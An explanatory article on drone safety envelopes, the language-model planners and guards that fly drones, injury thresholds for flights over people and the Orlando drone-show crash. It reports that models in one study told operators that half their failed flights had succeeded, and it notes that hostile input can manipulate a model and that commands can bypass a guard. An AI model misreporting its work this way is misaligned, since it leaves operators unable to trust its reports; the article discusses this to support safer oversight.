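# Unsafe drone commands that stay inside geofence and altitude limits

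## What does a drone's safety envelope check?

A drone's safety envelope is the set of positions and speeds that its software permits. Nearly all drones carry an autopilot, the onboard software that stabilises the aircraft and carries out movement commands such as "climb to 20 metres" or "fly to this point". Developers put limits around the autopilot because drones drift, lose their radio link and sometimes receive bad commands. The most common limits are a maximum altitude and a geofence, a map boundary that the software either stops the drone from crossing or warns about. The envelope also includes any speed limit.

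A safety envelope limits where a drone can be. Much of the harm a drone can do depends on other facts, such as who is underneath it, what its camera points at or whether it is about to drop something. It can therefore cause harm at a legal height and well inside the geofence. US law leaves these risks to the pilot. The rules for small drones, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), require the pilot to assess before every flight where people and property are on the ground.

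A language model can now do part of the pilot's job. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, December 2026) describes a hobby project in which Anthropic's model Claude flew a toy drone around a room to find a picture on the wall. The drone accepts plain-text commands such as "takeoff" or "forward 50". Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a more systematic test, in which the company Andon Labs split the job of finding and following a person indoors into five parts and tried 15 models on each. On four of the five parts, the best runs of the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, beat a baseline that engineers had built with coding agents. On the real drone, the model also flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

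### From a request to a flight

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what happens when an operator types a command such as "film the square from low down". It presents DroneServer, a system that connects language models to the two main open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot.

The operator starts with the most information. They know which square they mean, whether it is market day and why they want the film, but their six-word command includes very little of this.

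A host program adds a description of every command the drone accepts to those words and sends both to the model. DroneServer offers 98 commands, and their descriptions take up about 23,000 tokens (fragments of words) each time. The model acts as a language-model planner, turning the request into a sequence of tool calls, each a structured command with its numbers filled in. For the square, it might look up the coordinates with a map service, then call for a take-off to 6 m, a flight to the centre and a slow pass along each side. The model alone chose 6 m as the meaning of "low down".

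The planner has the text of the request, the tools' reports, and general knowledge from its training, which presumably includes the fact that town squares tend to have people in them. It has no view of the square unless someone has connected a camera, and it has no clock. When Ramos Silva and Burke told models to hold position for about ten seconds, only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that.

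Each tool call then reaches a guard, which is software outside the planner that can refuse or change a command before it gets to the autopilot. DroneServer's guard runs on a computer on the ground and applies a fixed sequence of checks. It checks whether the client has permission to issue commands, whether the aircraft's present state allows this command, whether the altitude, speed and coordinates are within bounds, and whether the target is inside the geofence. The guard bases these checks on the call's arguments and recent telemetry, the measurements that the aircraft sends back. For the flight to the centre of the square, the arguments are a latitude, a longitude, a height and perhaps a speed. They no longer include the word "film", and they contain no information about whether a parade is crossing the square.

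A command that passes goes to the autopilot over MAVLink, the message protocol that PX4 and ArduPilot share. The autopilot estimates the aircraft's position, corrects its attitude hundreds of times a second and runs its own failsafes, which are automatic responses to problems such as a lost link or a low battery. It has the best information in the chain about the drone's position, but no information about why the drone is there.

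Other designs give the model less to do. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model only extracts the destinations and constraints from the pilot's instructions. Conventional algorithms then choose a route and adjust it to avoid published airspace, and a safety pilot watches the flight and can step in. The route planning also takes population density into account, which most envelopes don't. But a density figure describes a district in general and doesn't show how crowded a particular square is at a given hour.

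### Fences, ceilings and what happens at the edge

The simplest fence is a cylinder. PX4's *Geofence* page describes one centred on the home position, normally the take-off point, with a maximum radius and a maximum altitude. If *x* and *y* are the drone's horizontal distances from home and *z* is its height above it, the test for a fence of radius *R* and height *H* is

x² + y² ≤ R² and z ≤ H.

Operators can also draw polygons and circles on a map and mark each as an area the drone must stay inside or outside. PX4 applies its fences in every flight mode, including manual, so they also apply to flights planned by a language model. But someone has to set the limits. The manual from the drone maker DeltaQuad lists both the maximum radius and the maximum altitude as "disabled" by default.

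Altitude can be measured from several places. ArduPilot measures its altitude limits from the home position by default, according to its *Fences* page. The US legal ceiling, by contrast, is 400 feet (about 122 m) above the ground beneath the aircraft, with an allowance for flights close to tall structures. The corresponding European rule, EASA's *UAS.OPEN.010 General provisions*, requires a drone over hilly terrain to stay within 120 m of the closest point of the earth's surface.

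If a drone takes off from the top of a 100 m hill with its software ceiling set to 120 m above the takeoff point, it can fly 220 m above the valley floor without breaching that ceiling. This is far over the legal limit. ArduPilot can measure altitude from the terrain instead, but it then needs a terrain database and will not arm the motors until the data is available. It also supports a minimum altitude, which it switches off automatically for landing.

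When a command or a position would break a limit, the response depends on which piece of software detects it. A guard acts on the command before the drone moves. It can refuse the command, as DroneServer does, and return the broken rule along with a remedy the planner can use. Or it can clamp the value, replacing it with the nearest permitted one. Under a 120 m ceiling, a command to climb to 200 m becomes a command to climb to 120 m. Clamping keeps the mission going, but the resulting flight differs from the one requested.

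The autopilot checks the drone's measured position against the fence, so it normally acts after the drone has crossed the line. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* page lists the possible actions: a warning, holding position, returning home, landing, or terminating the flight by shutting off the controllers. Returning home is a common choice. Before a pre-planned mission begins, PX4 also checks that the mission's path does not conflict with a fence.

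These responses make sense for a drone that is leaving its permitted area, but they can still cause harm. A drone that holds position at the fence, for example, will hover over anyone standing there. The request about the square triggers none of these responses, because a drone 6 m above the middle of the square has crossed no boundary.

### A worked case: PEACE

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, June 2026) presents a system for PX4 drones in which the division between planner and guard is unusually easy to see. The name stands for "Planner-Executor Agent with Constraint Enforcement".

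PEACE normally calls its language model once per request, whereas many agents call the model again after each action. The model receives fixed instructions (the available tools, the mission rules and the required format) along with the operator's request, the drone's current state and a description of the scene. It returns brief reasoning and an ordered list of tool calls. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is `takeoff(5)` followed by `forward(3)`. A separate program, the executor, runs the calls in order. It calls the model again only if a tool call fails, and only a limited number of times.

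The description of the scene comes from the drone's cameras. A detector finds objects, and a depth measurement gives each one a 3D position. The system keeps a timestamped history of what it has found. Where Uysal and colleagues' test prompts mention objects, they refer to five kinds: person, car, bench, traffic light and fire hydrant. So PEACE can find people and can often locate them in metres relative to the drone.

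The guard sits between the plan and the autopilot and enforces a permitted altitude band and a horizontal geofence around the take-off point. If a commanded altitude is outside the band, the guard clamps it to the nearest permitted value. If a move would take the drone outside the geofence, the guard aborts the call and reports a structured failure, which can trigger a new plan. The paper's list of failures also includes actions rejected at the altitude limit, which does not quite match its description of clamping. The paper calls the check "purely geometric" and notes that it can therefore be verified independently of the language model.

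The guard does not use the detections. If PEACE were given the request about the square and detected a dozen people, their positions would go into the text that the planner receives. The model may or may not plan a route that keeps clear of them. The guard then compares the planned height with the altitude band and the planned position with the fence, so the same plan would get the same result if the square were empty. The scene description is also not updated after planning, so someone who walks into the square later has no effect on the plan unless a tool call happens to fail. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that this open-loop planning is brittle in scenes that change during a mission.

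Leaving the detections out is defensible, because an engineer can completely verify a comparison of coordinates, while a guard that relied on a detector would miss every person the detector missed. But it weakens one of the paper's claims, that the geometric check supplies what recent drone safety benchmarks require on collision avoidance and regulatory compliance. A fence around the take-off point doesn't stop the drone from hitting a lamp post inside it. The check also covers only something close to the regulatory altitude ceiling, and leaves out the rules that depend on where people are. Gorpynich's hobby project does better on collisions. Its guard estimates distances from the camera image and refuses any move that would end within 0.35 m of something it has detected, although it treats a person like any other surface.

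The evidence on how well PEACE works is thin. Uysal and colleagues wrote 108 test prompts, of which 8 concern safety violations and the rest cover ordinary flying, such as take-offs, waypoints, geometric paths and searches for objects. They tested only in simulation, describe the results as preliminary and give no success rates. Commands with explicit distances and heights produced the most reliable plans, which makes sense because those numbers map directly to numbers in a tool call, while a phrase like "low down" doesn't. The only safety interventions they describe are at the altitude limit and the geofence, so the tests don't show how the system would handle a harmful request that stays within both.

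### What envelopes do well

A safety envelope is still useful. A drone that flies away or climbs into an airliner's path is a serious danger, and the envelope's geometric check handles that danger better than a language model could.

A drone's safety envelope checks commands extremely quickly. In DroneServer, the checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds to a command, while a single model turn takes a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. A drone moving at 10 metres per second travels about a millimetre during the checks and up to 31 metres during a model turn. The 0.12 milliseconds is only the time needed to refuse a command, and stopping a drone that is already moving takes longer. In Gorpynich's set-up, Claude needed 5.6 seconds for each decision, which is far too slow for anything urgent.

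The check is also simple enough to test properly. Whether a point lies inside a fence has one right answer, which a tester can work out in advance without knowing what the operator intended. Ramos Silva and Burke ran 937 unit tests on their tools and safety checks, plus 29 deliberate attempts at misuse. They found real defects, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a geofence breach, but tests can expose this kind of error and a programmer can fix it within days. An equivalent test for a model's judgement about a crowd is much harder to define.

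The fence's most important property is probably its independence from the model. Language models make mistakes, and hostile text in their input can manipulate them. Their reports of what happened are also unreliable. In the DroneServer trials, the models reported 62 of 124 failed flights to the operator as successes. The fence does not rely on these reports, and no aircraft left the zone in 110 simulated trials that included an order to fly far outside it. Aviation engineers call this design runtime assurance, in which a simple, checkable monitor limits a complex component that cannot be verified.

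This independence depends on a correct position estimate, because the guard has no other way to locate the aircraft. The command also has to pass through the guard. Ramos Silva and Burke note that a command from another program connected to the same drone over MAVLink would bypass their server, leaving only whatever fence someone has set in the autopilot.

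## Why can no boundary in space rule out these harms?

Even if the position estimate is right, every command passes through the guard, and the drone never crosses the boundary, it can still fly over a crowd or hover at a window. Better fence software would not change this, because the limitation comes from the input the guard receives.

### Two flights with the same coordinates

On Tuesday, a groundskeeper asks for a film of an empty playing field, and the planner turns the request into a series of passes at 15 m. On Saturday, the groundskeeper makes the same request while a few thousand people are standing on the field for a concert, and the planner issues the same tool calls.

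Write the drone's position at time *t* as x(t). A guard that works on position alone is a function g, which takes x(t) and returns either "permit" or "refuse". If the two flights follow the same path at the same pace, then

x_Tuesday(t) = x_Saturday(t) for every t, and so g(x_Tuesday(t)) = g(x_Saturday(t)) for every t.

The guard can either permit both flights, which lets a drone pass low over a crowd, or refuse both, which stops the groundskeeper from making a harmless film. Redrawing the boundary only changes which of these mistakes the guard makes. Wind will make the real flights differ by a few centimetres, but that difference is unrelated to the concert.

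More measurements of the aircraft don't help, since its speed, heading and battery level can also be the same on Tuesday and Saturday. A geofence monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) takes only latitude, longitude, height, speed along three axes and two figures for GPS accuracy as inputs. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) also defines its floor, ceiling and fence in terms of the aircraft's height and position. Its method can stop a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crosses a fence, but it would work the same way on both days. A clock would distinguish the days, but someone who knew about the concert would still have to specify how the guard should treat them differently.

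Computer security has an older version of this argument. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, classified monitors (programs that watch another program and stop it before it breaks a rule) by the information they keep. One proof uses four events, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a rule that permits only the orders *abcd* and *badc*. A monitor that records which events have happened, but not their order, is in the same state after *ab* as after *ba*. To permit both allowed orders, it must accept either *c* or *d* next, so it also lets through the forbidden order *abdc*. Fong also proved that monitors which distinguish more histories can enforce more rules, and that memoryless monitors, which judge each event by itself, can enforce the fewest. A plain geofence check is a memoryless monitor.

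*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test for household robots built on the same logic. Each of its 1,512 pairs combines one picture of a room with two instructions, one safe and one hazardous. In a room with a candle and curtains, for example, lighting the candle on the coffee table is fine, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill is a fire risk. A checker that uses only the picture gives both instructions the same verdict, so it cannot judge both correctly in any pair. The playing field example is the reverse, because the instruction stays the same and the scene changes.

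The results also suggest that more input may not be enough to identify these harms. The models in the test received both the picture and the instruction, but the 13 main ones judged only 24.1% of pairs correctly on average. These included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are well behind the best current models.

This argument rules out boundaries in physical space, but not a guard that also takes in who is below. The guard fails because it has too few inputs, so the solution is to give it more, though choosing them is hard. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) note that robotics has traditionally defined safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states, an approach supported by decades of mathematics. They argue that it is extremely difficult to define a state that also captures what the objects in a scene mean, and infeasible to list every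 rule that would then apply.

### The missing variables

Several US drone rules depend on information that the envelope lacks. The eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) sets a speed limit of 100 miles per hour and a 400-foot ceiling, and a guard can check both as numbers. But coordinates alone are not enough to check several of its other rules. It forbids many flights over people, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, and bans dropping objects in a way that creates an undue hazard. It also requires drones to give way to all other aircraft and to obey temporary flight restrictions, which are short-lived official closures of airspace.

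The table lists the missing variable for each hazard, with a harmless flight that has the same positions.

| Hazard | What the envelope lacks | Harmless flight with the same positions | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying over people | Who is below | The field is empty | Surroundings |
| Looking into a home | Where the camera points | The camera points at a damaged gutter | Action other than movement |
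| Following someone | How long the drone has stayed near one person | Nobody is on the path | History and surroundings |
| Dropping an object | What the drone releases | The drone releases nothing | Action other than movement |
| Meeting another aircraft | What else is flying | The sky is otherwise empty | Surroundings |
| Entering a temporary closure | Which airspace is closed today | The flight takes place a day earlier | Surroundings |
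| Flying out of sight | Whether the pilot can see the drone | The pilot stands on the other side of a building | Surroundings |

The kinds of gap matter because they call for different repairs.

A safety check that lacks information about the drone's surroundings needs a new source, such as a camera, a radio receiver or an up-to-date list of closures. The information needed can be quite specific. For example, US rules allow a drone to fly over someone inside a stationary car that gives reasonable protection from a falling drone. Once that person gets out, the same flight is generally illegal unless the drone meets the standards for flying over people, even though its coordinates have not changed.

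When the safety of a command depends on the drone's history, the rule that checks it needs memory. *History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (Altunkaya, Demir and colleagues, 2026) explains why with two flights, A and B, that reach the same state. A has had the more dangerous recent past, so the designer wants to permit fewer actions after A than after B. Call the permitted sets U_A and U_B, with U_A inside U_B. A rule that depends only on the present state has to assign the same set to both flights. To be safe after A, that set must fit inside U_A, so flight B loses every action that is in U_B but not in U_A.

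Altunkaya and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated aircraft flying close to its maximum safe nose angle. In the 36 cases they used for tuning, a filter with memory followed the commanded manoeuvre with 27.2% less error on average than one without. Both filters kept to the same safety requirements. The filter's memory recorded a physical margin, which is far easier to record than time spent near a particular person.

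A memory of the drone's own position would not be enough for that. A roof inspection and a neighbour spying on a bedroom can both leave a log of the drone hovering at one point for 20 minutes. The guard would also need to know who was there and whether it was the same person throughout. Checking each step more carefully may not solve the problem either. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test of household-style robot tasks, includes hazards that arise only over a long series of actions. Its results show that models that judge single actions well do not necessarily produce safe plans.

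Some harmful commands do not move the drone at all. The guard in PEACE, the system by Uysal and colleagues, is built to check motion commands. A command to open a gripper or tilt a camera has no target height or position, so this kind of check cannot compare it with the fence. A guard can instead check the command's name. The DroneServer system by Ramos Silva and Burke puts destructive commands, such as cutting the motors, in a separate category and does not run them on the first request. But checking the name is enough only in the simplest cases. Opening a gripper completes a delivery if the parcel is resting on a landing pad, but could injure someone if it is 30 m above a pavement.

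*From Words to Safety* (2025) provides some experimental evidence for the general point. It tested robots that had to reach a goal while obeying rules about the meaning of a scene as well as its geometry, such as not going beneath a given object. A filter that handled only geometry rarely satisfied those rules, while one that was also given the rules in words did so consistently. The first result was almost guaranteed, since the geometric filter had no access to the rules.

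### Smaller envelopes

In some places, the envelope can be made small enough that nothing harmful fits inside. For example, Ramos Silva and Burke flew their real drones in netted cages, with the software fence just inside the net, a 3 m ceiling and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors.

The net matters more than the coordinates because a position inside the cage indicates whether people are nearby only if someone controls who enters. The same coordinates in a public park would not show that, and Ramos Silva and Burke say that their flights provide no evidence about operation in the open. A closed warehouse or a fenced-off quarry can serve the same purpose as the net. But if a worker comes in through an unlocked door, the guard will still permit flights.

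In places that nobody controls, the smaller envelope also rules out useful flights. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) points out that a rule stricter than the intended one still prevents every violation, but may also ban harmless behaviour. At the extreme, a rule that permits nothing is perfectly safe. To guarantee that no one was ever underneath the drone, a fixed fence would have to exclude every spot where a person might stand, which outdoors is nearly everywhere useful.

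*Where you can fly (points 3 to 9)*, by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), tells pilots of most heavier drones to stay at least 50 m horizontally from anyone who is not involved in the flight. One person on the centre spot of a full-size football pitch therefore puts almost nine-tenths of the pitch off limits. A fixed fence could guarantee the same distance only by leaving 50 m around every place that person could walk to, at all hours, even when nobody is there.

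### Fences that move with people

The 50 m rule suggests a better design, because it describes a boundary that travels with each person. The CAA advises pilots to picture a cylinder around the person, reaching all the way up to the legal height limit. A drone that flies higher than 50 m should keep the same distance horizontally, so a drone at 80 m stays 80 m away. If p(t) is the drone's horizontal position, z(t) its height in metres and q(t) the person's position, the condition is

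|p(t) − q(t)| ≥ max(50, z(t)).

The rule has to hold for every uninvolved person nearby. It lets the guard permit Tuesday's flight and refuse Saturday's, which no fixed geofence could do.

A distance rule can prohibit harmful commands that a spatial boundary allows because it depends on where people are, q(t), as well as on the drone's own position. The drone's GPS receiver supplies p(t) and z(t), but q(t) requires a system that detects people, and the rule protects only those it detects. The distance also applies to people inside buildings and vehicles, whom a camera may never see. The system must also distinguish uninvolved people from those involved in the flight, since the groundskeeper is allowed to stand closer than a passer-by. That distinction depends on an agreement between people rather than on anything visible.

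PEACE already produces detections and marks those whose depth estimate is unreliable, but its guard doesn't use them. If it did, it would need a rule for the unreliable ones. Stopping the drone for every unreliable detection would interrupt many harmless flights, while ignoring them would sometimes let the drone fly over a person.

A moving fence also requires a different kind of guard. A drone crosses a fixed fence only by moving, so a guard that checks each command can prevent most breaches. When the fence moves with a person, that person can cause a breach by walking up to a hovering drone, with no command for the guard to check. Walking 10 m takes about seven seconds at an ordinary pace. The guard would have to check the distance continuously and start a manoeuvre itself.

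Organisers of a planned event can help by publishing a temporary fence in advance. This might be enough for Saturday's concert, because the guard could still compare coordinates with a map, which a person would have updated to show the event. A temporary fence doesn't protect an unplanned gathering or someone walking a dog. The CAA also warns that the restrictions stored in a drone's software may be out of date.

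### Minimum heights and speed limits

Operators can also set a minimum height. This keeps the propellers away from people and makes a drone less intrusive, although a zoom lens can undo much of the privacy benefit. But a higher minimum makes a fall more dangerous. If air resistance is ignored, the energy of the impact is proportional to the height, so a fall from 30 m delivers twice the energy of a fall from 15 m. A higher minimum also moves drones closer to the air ambulances, police helicopters and military aircraft that may be flying below the legal ceiling.

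A speed limit shortens stopping distances and makes collisions less severe. The CAA's advice to keep further from people when flying fast reflects the same concern. But hovering at a window requires no speed, and following someone who is walking requires little. Even the 2 metres per second that Ramos Silva and Burke allowed in their cages is faster than most people walk. A limit low enough to stop a drone from following a pedestrian would make it useless for almost anything else.

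### Keeping the envelope and adding to it

The fence is still useful. Ramos Silva and Burke also tested MAVLinkMCP, the open-source project that DroneServer grew out of, which has no geofence. When they told models to fly to a point far outside the permitted zone, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. With DroneServer's fence, no aircraft left the zone. The models declined the order in some of those trials, and the fence blocked it in the other 62.

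The safety envelope is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the safety envelope and adds a second layer, because a plan can stay within physical limits and still be wrong. Schneider gives a general reason this can work, which is that monitors running together enforce all of their rules. Engineers can thus leave a tested geofence unchanged and add a separate check for people below the drone.

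The result also applies to drones, but Schneider's monitors enforce a rule by halting a program, and a drone in the air cannot halt in that sense. Any check that engineers add must therefore cover the fence's own emergency responses, such as hovering or landing, as well as the planner's commands.

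## How dangerous is a drone flying over people?

A drone can hurt the people below it by hitting them, cutting them with its rotors or catching fire. Blunt impact is the most significant kind of injury, according to Mississippi State University, which leads ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drone safety for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A briefing by ASSURE (2017) lists what affects each hazard. The harm from an impact depends on the drone's mass, speed and materials. The harm from a rotor depends on how fast it turns and how thick and stiff its blades are. Batteries and fuel can start fires.

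In *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children*, Khan and Brown (2021) found 26 children with drone injuries in ten years of US emergency department data. Eleven had cuts and seven had bruises or grazes, and more than half of the injuries were to the head or face. Hospitals admitted only two, one of them a 21-month-old with a cut cornea. Khan and Brown also cite case reports of a skull fracture in a 13-year-old and a ruptured eye in a nine-year-old. In an earlier study of all ages, 49% of patients had cuts to the hand or fingers, which suggests that many were handling the drone.

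These records are a poor guide to the risk for a crowd. In nine of the 26 cases, the drone did not hit the child. One boy broke his leg jumping off a roof to get his drone out of a tree. Khan and Brown searched only the records for toy vehicles, so they probably missed accidents with larger drones. The total number of flights is also unknown, so the injury rate per flight cannot be calculated.

Fire is the least documented hazard. One of the 26 children, a three-month-old, inhaled smoke when a drone battery exploded at home. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a crash at Aberporth Airport in Wales that started a small lithium battery fire. The airport's fire service put the fire out quickly, but most places where drones fly have no fire crew on site.

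### A fall from 30 metres

Suppose a 0.9 kg drone loses power while hovering 30 m above a field. Without air resistance, it would hit the ground about 2.5 seconds later at a speed of

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 30) ≈ 24 m/s,

or about 54 miles per hour. Its kinetic energy would be

E = mgh = 0.9 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 265 J,

which is about 195 foot-pounds, the unit that US rules use.

Air resistance reduces this. A falling object approaches a terminal speed, v_T, at which drag balances its weight. If drag grows with the square of speed, the speed after a fall of height h is given by

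v² = v_T² (1 − e^(−2gh/v_T²)).

If its terminal speed is 20 m/s, the drone would hit at about 17.6 m/s with 139 J of kinetic energy, roughly half the first estimate. The terminal speed depends on the drone's shape and how it tumbles.

A drone that loses power while flying at 10 m/s would travel up to 25 m forward as it falls. A check for people directly underneath would therefore miss some of those in danger, whereas the UK's 50 m rule would protect them.

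Crowd density matters at least as much as the energy. A drone 27 cm wide that falls straight down will hit anyone standing within about 0.4 m of its path, an area of roughly half a square metre. In a crowd with two people per square metre, it would hit one person on average. In a park with one person per 100 square metres, the chance of hitting anyone would be about 1 in 200.

### Energy at impact and energy transferred

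The drone carries 265 J into the collision, but only part of that energy reaches the person. The drone may strike a glancing blow and keep moving, or its arms may snap and its shell crumple, absorbing some of the energy.

A drone's construction affects how much of the collision energy goes into a person's skull. Suppose, in a simplified collision ignoring the neck's effect, that the drone hits a 4.5 kg head squarely at 24 m/s and does not bounce. Because momentum is conserved, the two move off together at about 4 m/s, with a combined kinetic energy of about 44 J. The other 221 J goes into deforming the drone, the head or both. A flexible plastic drone absorbs much of this energy, while a rigid metal object of the same weight absorbs less, so more goes into the skull.

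For two of the four US categories of flight over people, eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* requires that a drone cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) or 25 foot-pounds (34 J) of energy, depending on the category. A rigid 0.9 kg object that transferred all its energy would reach those limits after falling 1.7 m and 3.8 m. A drone of that weight can qualify for flight at normal heights only if it falls slowly, for example under a parachute, or if most of its energy is not transferred to the person.

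### The US rules on flight over people

The basic US rule, which Rupprecht Law quotes in full, bans flying a small drone over anyone unless that person is directly taking part in the flight, that person is sheltered by a roof or a stationary vehicle, or the flight fits one of four categories the FAA introduced in 2021.

| Category | What the aircraft must satisfy | Flight over people | Flight over open-air assemblies |
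|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 lb (250 g) with everything attached; no exposed rotors that would cut skin | Allowed | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |
| 2 | Injury below the 11 foot-pound limit; no exposed rotors that would cut skin; no safety defects | Allowed | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |
| 3 | Injury below the 25 foot-pound limit; no exposed rotors that would cut skin; no safety defects | Only over a closed site where everyone has notice, or without sustained flight over anyone who is neither taking part nor sheltered | Banned |
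| 4 | Has an FAA airworthiness certificate | Within the operating limits for that aircraft | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |

Remote ID broadcasts a drone's identity and location. This helps the police find a reckless pilot, but it doesn't reduce the force of impact if the drone falls on someone.

Category 1 has no injury test. A 250 g drone falling 30 m without drag would hit with 74 J of energy, and the rules rely on its low weight and covered rotors to limit harm. The weight limit applies throughout the flight and includes anything attached, so adding a small camera can disqualify a drone. For Categories 2 and 3, whoever makes or modifies the drone must show by test, analysis or inspection that it meets the injury limit, and the FAA must accept the declaration. None of the categories mentions batteries, but a fire risk would presumably count as a safety defect.

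None of these conditions depends on position alone.

| Condition | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Weight, injury limit and rotors | Aircraft |
| Airworthiness certificate | Aircraft |
| Remote ID is working | Aircraft |
| The person is taking part in the flight | People |
| The person is under a roof or in a stationary vehicle | People and what shelters them |
| Everyone on the site knows a drone may fly over | People |
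| The site is closed to the public | Position and who controls entry |
| The people below form an open-air assembly | People and position |
| Flight over someone is sustained | People and position over time |

The requirements for the aircraft are the easiest to check automatically. An operator can record the drone's category before take-off, and a guard can block flights that the category does not allow. But a drone can qualify for more than one category in different modes or configurations, as long as the pilot cannot switch between them by accident. If a language-model planner could change the mode with a tool call, the guard would need to check that call too.

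The conditions on people are harder to check in software, even with a perfect camera. The rules on flight over people don't specify how many people make a gathering an open-air assembly or how many seconds make a flight "sustained". A human pilot can use common sense, but a programmer has to choose thresholds, and a court or the FAA might later disagree with them.

A distance rule like the UK's is simpler to automate, because the guard can enforce it without an estimate of how badly the drone would injure someone. The US categories set no such distance, which gives makers of light or soft drones useful freedom but makes legality depend on a test done long before the flight.

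### Impact tests on dummies and cadavers

ASSURE ran the main tests of drone impacts on people. *Task A14* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme, which used 16 types of drone and other objects weighing 0.34 to 6 kg. The researchers first simulated motor and control failures in flight to learn how fast and at what angle drones fall. They then ran 155 simplified tests on the head and neck of a crash-test dummy, mostly at lower speeds, to find the most harmful orientation. Another 133 tests used full dummies at higher speeds, and 41 used human cadavers.

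Only one of 33 high-speed drone impacts on cadavers caused a visible bone injury, a better result than the researchers' earlier work had predicted. Arterburn and colleagues concluded that older estimates exaggerated the danger of drones that flex on impact.

However, the result covers a narrow range of injuries. An autopsy after such a test can reveal a fracture but not a concussion, which Arterburn and colleagues suspect may be common in higher-energy collisions. The dummies and the detailed computer head model represented an average-sized adult man, and the injury measures focused on the head, neck and brain. Results could be quite different for children, older people or blows to the chest.

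The number of tests was also small for the variety of possible impacts. The researchers estimated that testing one drone exhaustively would take over 640 impacts. The DJI Phantom 3, a quadcopter weighing about 1.2 kg, was used in 21 of the 41 cadaver tests. It is the only drone whose results they thought might be statistically significant.

### Disputes over the thresholds

Experts disagree about which quantity to limit. In 2016, an advisory committee recommended that the FAA limit kinetic energy per unit of contact area, which would treat a sharp corner as more dangerous than a flat surface. The FAA's final rules refer instead to energy transferred by a rigid object. But when the FAA asked ASSURE for a repeatable test based on transferred energy, the researchers replied that it is difficult to measure. They recorded the drone's energy before impact and the acceleration of the head, and estimated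 injuries from those.

The committee also proposed limits on the chance of serious injury when a drone hits someone. In its version of Category 2, the limit was 1%, and the drone would have to stay at least 20 feet above people and 10 feet to the side. In its Categories 3 and 4, the limit was 30%, with other precautions to make a collision unlikely. The cadaver tests are far too few to show that a drone meets the 1% limit. Researchers would need about 300 impacts without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%, and those impacts would have to represent the ways the drone might hit someone in actual use.

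Several of the older thresholds now look too strict. Arterburn and colleagues reject the fatality estimates of the Range Commanders Council, a US military body, as largely irrelevant to flexible drones. They also criticise a limit from ASSURE's own earlier work, which treated a peak head acceleration of 198 g (198 times the acceleration of gravity) as the onset of skull fracture. According to one risk curve, the chance of a skull fracture at 198 g is only 9%. A skull fracture can also rate as low as 2 on the injury scale that car-safety researchers use, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal) and classes injuries as "serious" from 3. Arterburn and colleagues call the limit very conservative but do not propose a replacement.

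However, they also found that the dummy's peak head acceleration in matched tests was 40% lower on average than the cadavers'. A drone that passes a test on a dummy might therefore accelerate a real head considerably more than the instruments recorded. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because the sensors sat on the cadavers' skulls, which can bend locally on impact.

Khan and Brown are more alarmed. They state that drones can fly five to six times faster than the speed needed to fracture a skull, but their source is a 1995 study of skull fracture in general. They also cite more relevant cadaver research by members of the ASSURE team, which they summarise as showing that fractures can occur at 22 m/s. That is slightly below the speed the 0.9 kg drone in the example would reach if it fell without drag. The two accounts are compatible if fractures at such speeds are possible but uncommon,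 as one injury in 33 impacts would suggest.

The evidence suggests that an adult hit by a 1 kg drone usually survives but can be severely injured. That is not safe enough for routine flights over a crowd, where a drone that fails will probably hit someone.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, thousands of people gathered at Lake Eola Park in Orlando, Florida, to watch a holiday light show by 500 drones. The operator, Sky Elements, had an FAA waiver for the show. Each drone weighed 2.18 pounds (0.99 kg), close to the weight in the falling-drone example. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, described the sequence of events in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

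The drones stood in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. About five of them did not accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and, with about five minutes left, restarted the whole fleet. The crew then removed two drones that still showed faults. The rest showed green and took off, but they had never received the file with the final flight paths.

At a drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, the drones should have risen in even layers, but some crossed paths, collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. His mother said that a blade had cut his mouth and that the drone had left an imprint on his chest (Claims Journal, 2024). He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

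The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing it and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous for the audience. They landed without further incident. An automatic guard that stopped all the drones at the first sign of trouble might have caused more collisions.

The NTSB completed its investigation in September 2026, and WDBO, a local radio station, describes the findings in *NTSB* (2026). The show's centre in the software was about 5 m from where it should have been, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, enough to move a point 150 m from the pivot by about 18 m, and this error brought the show about 18 m closer to the spectators. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to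 position the show's centre over the actual launch site.

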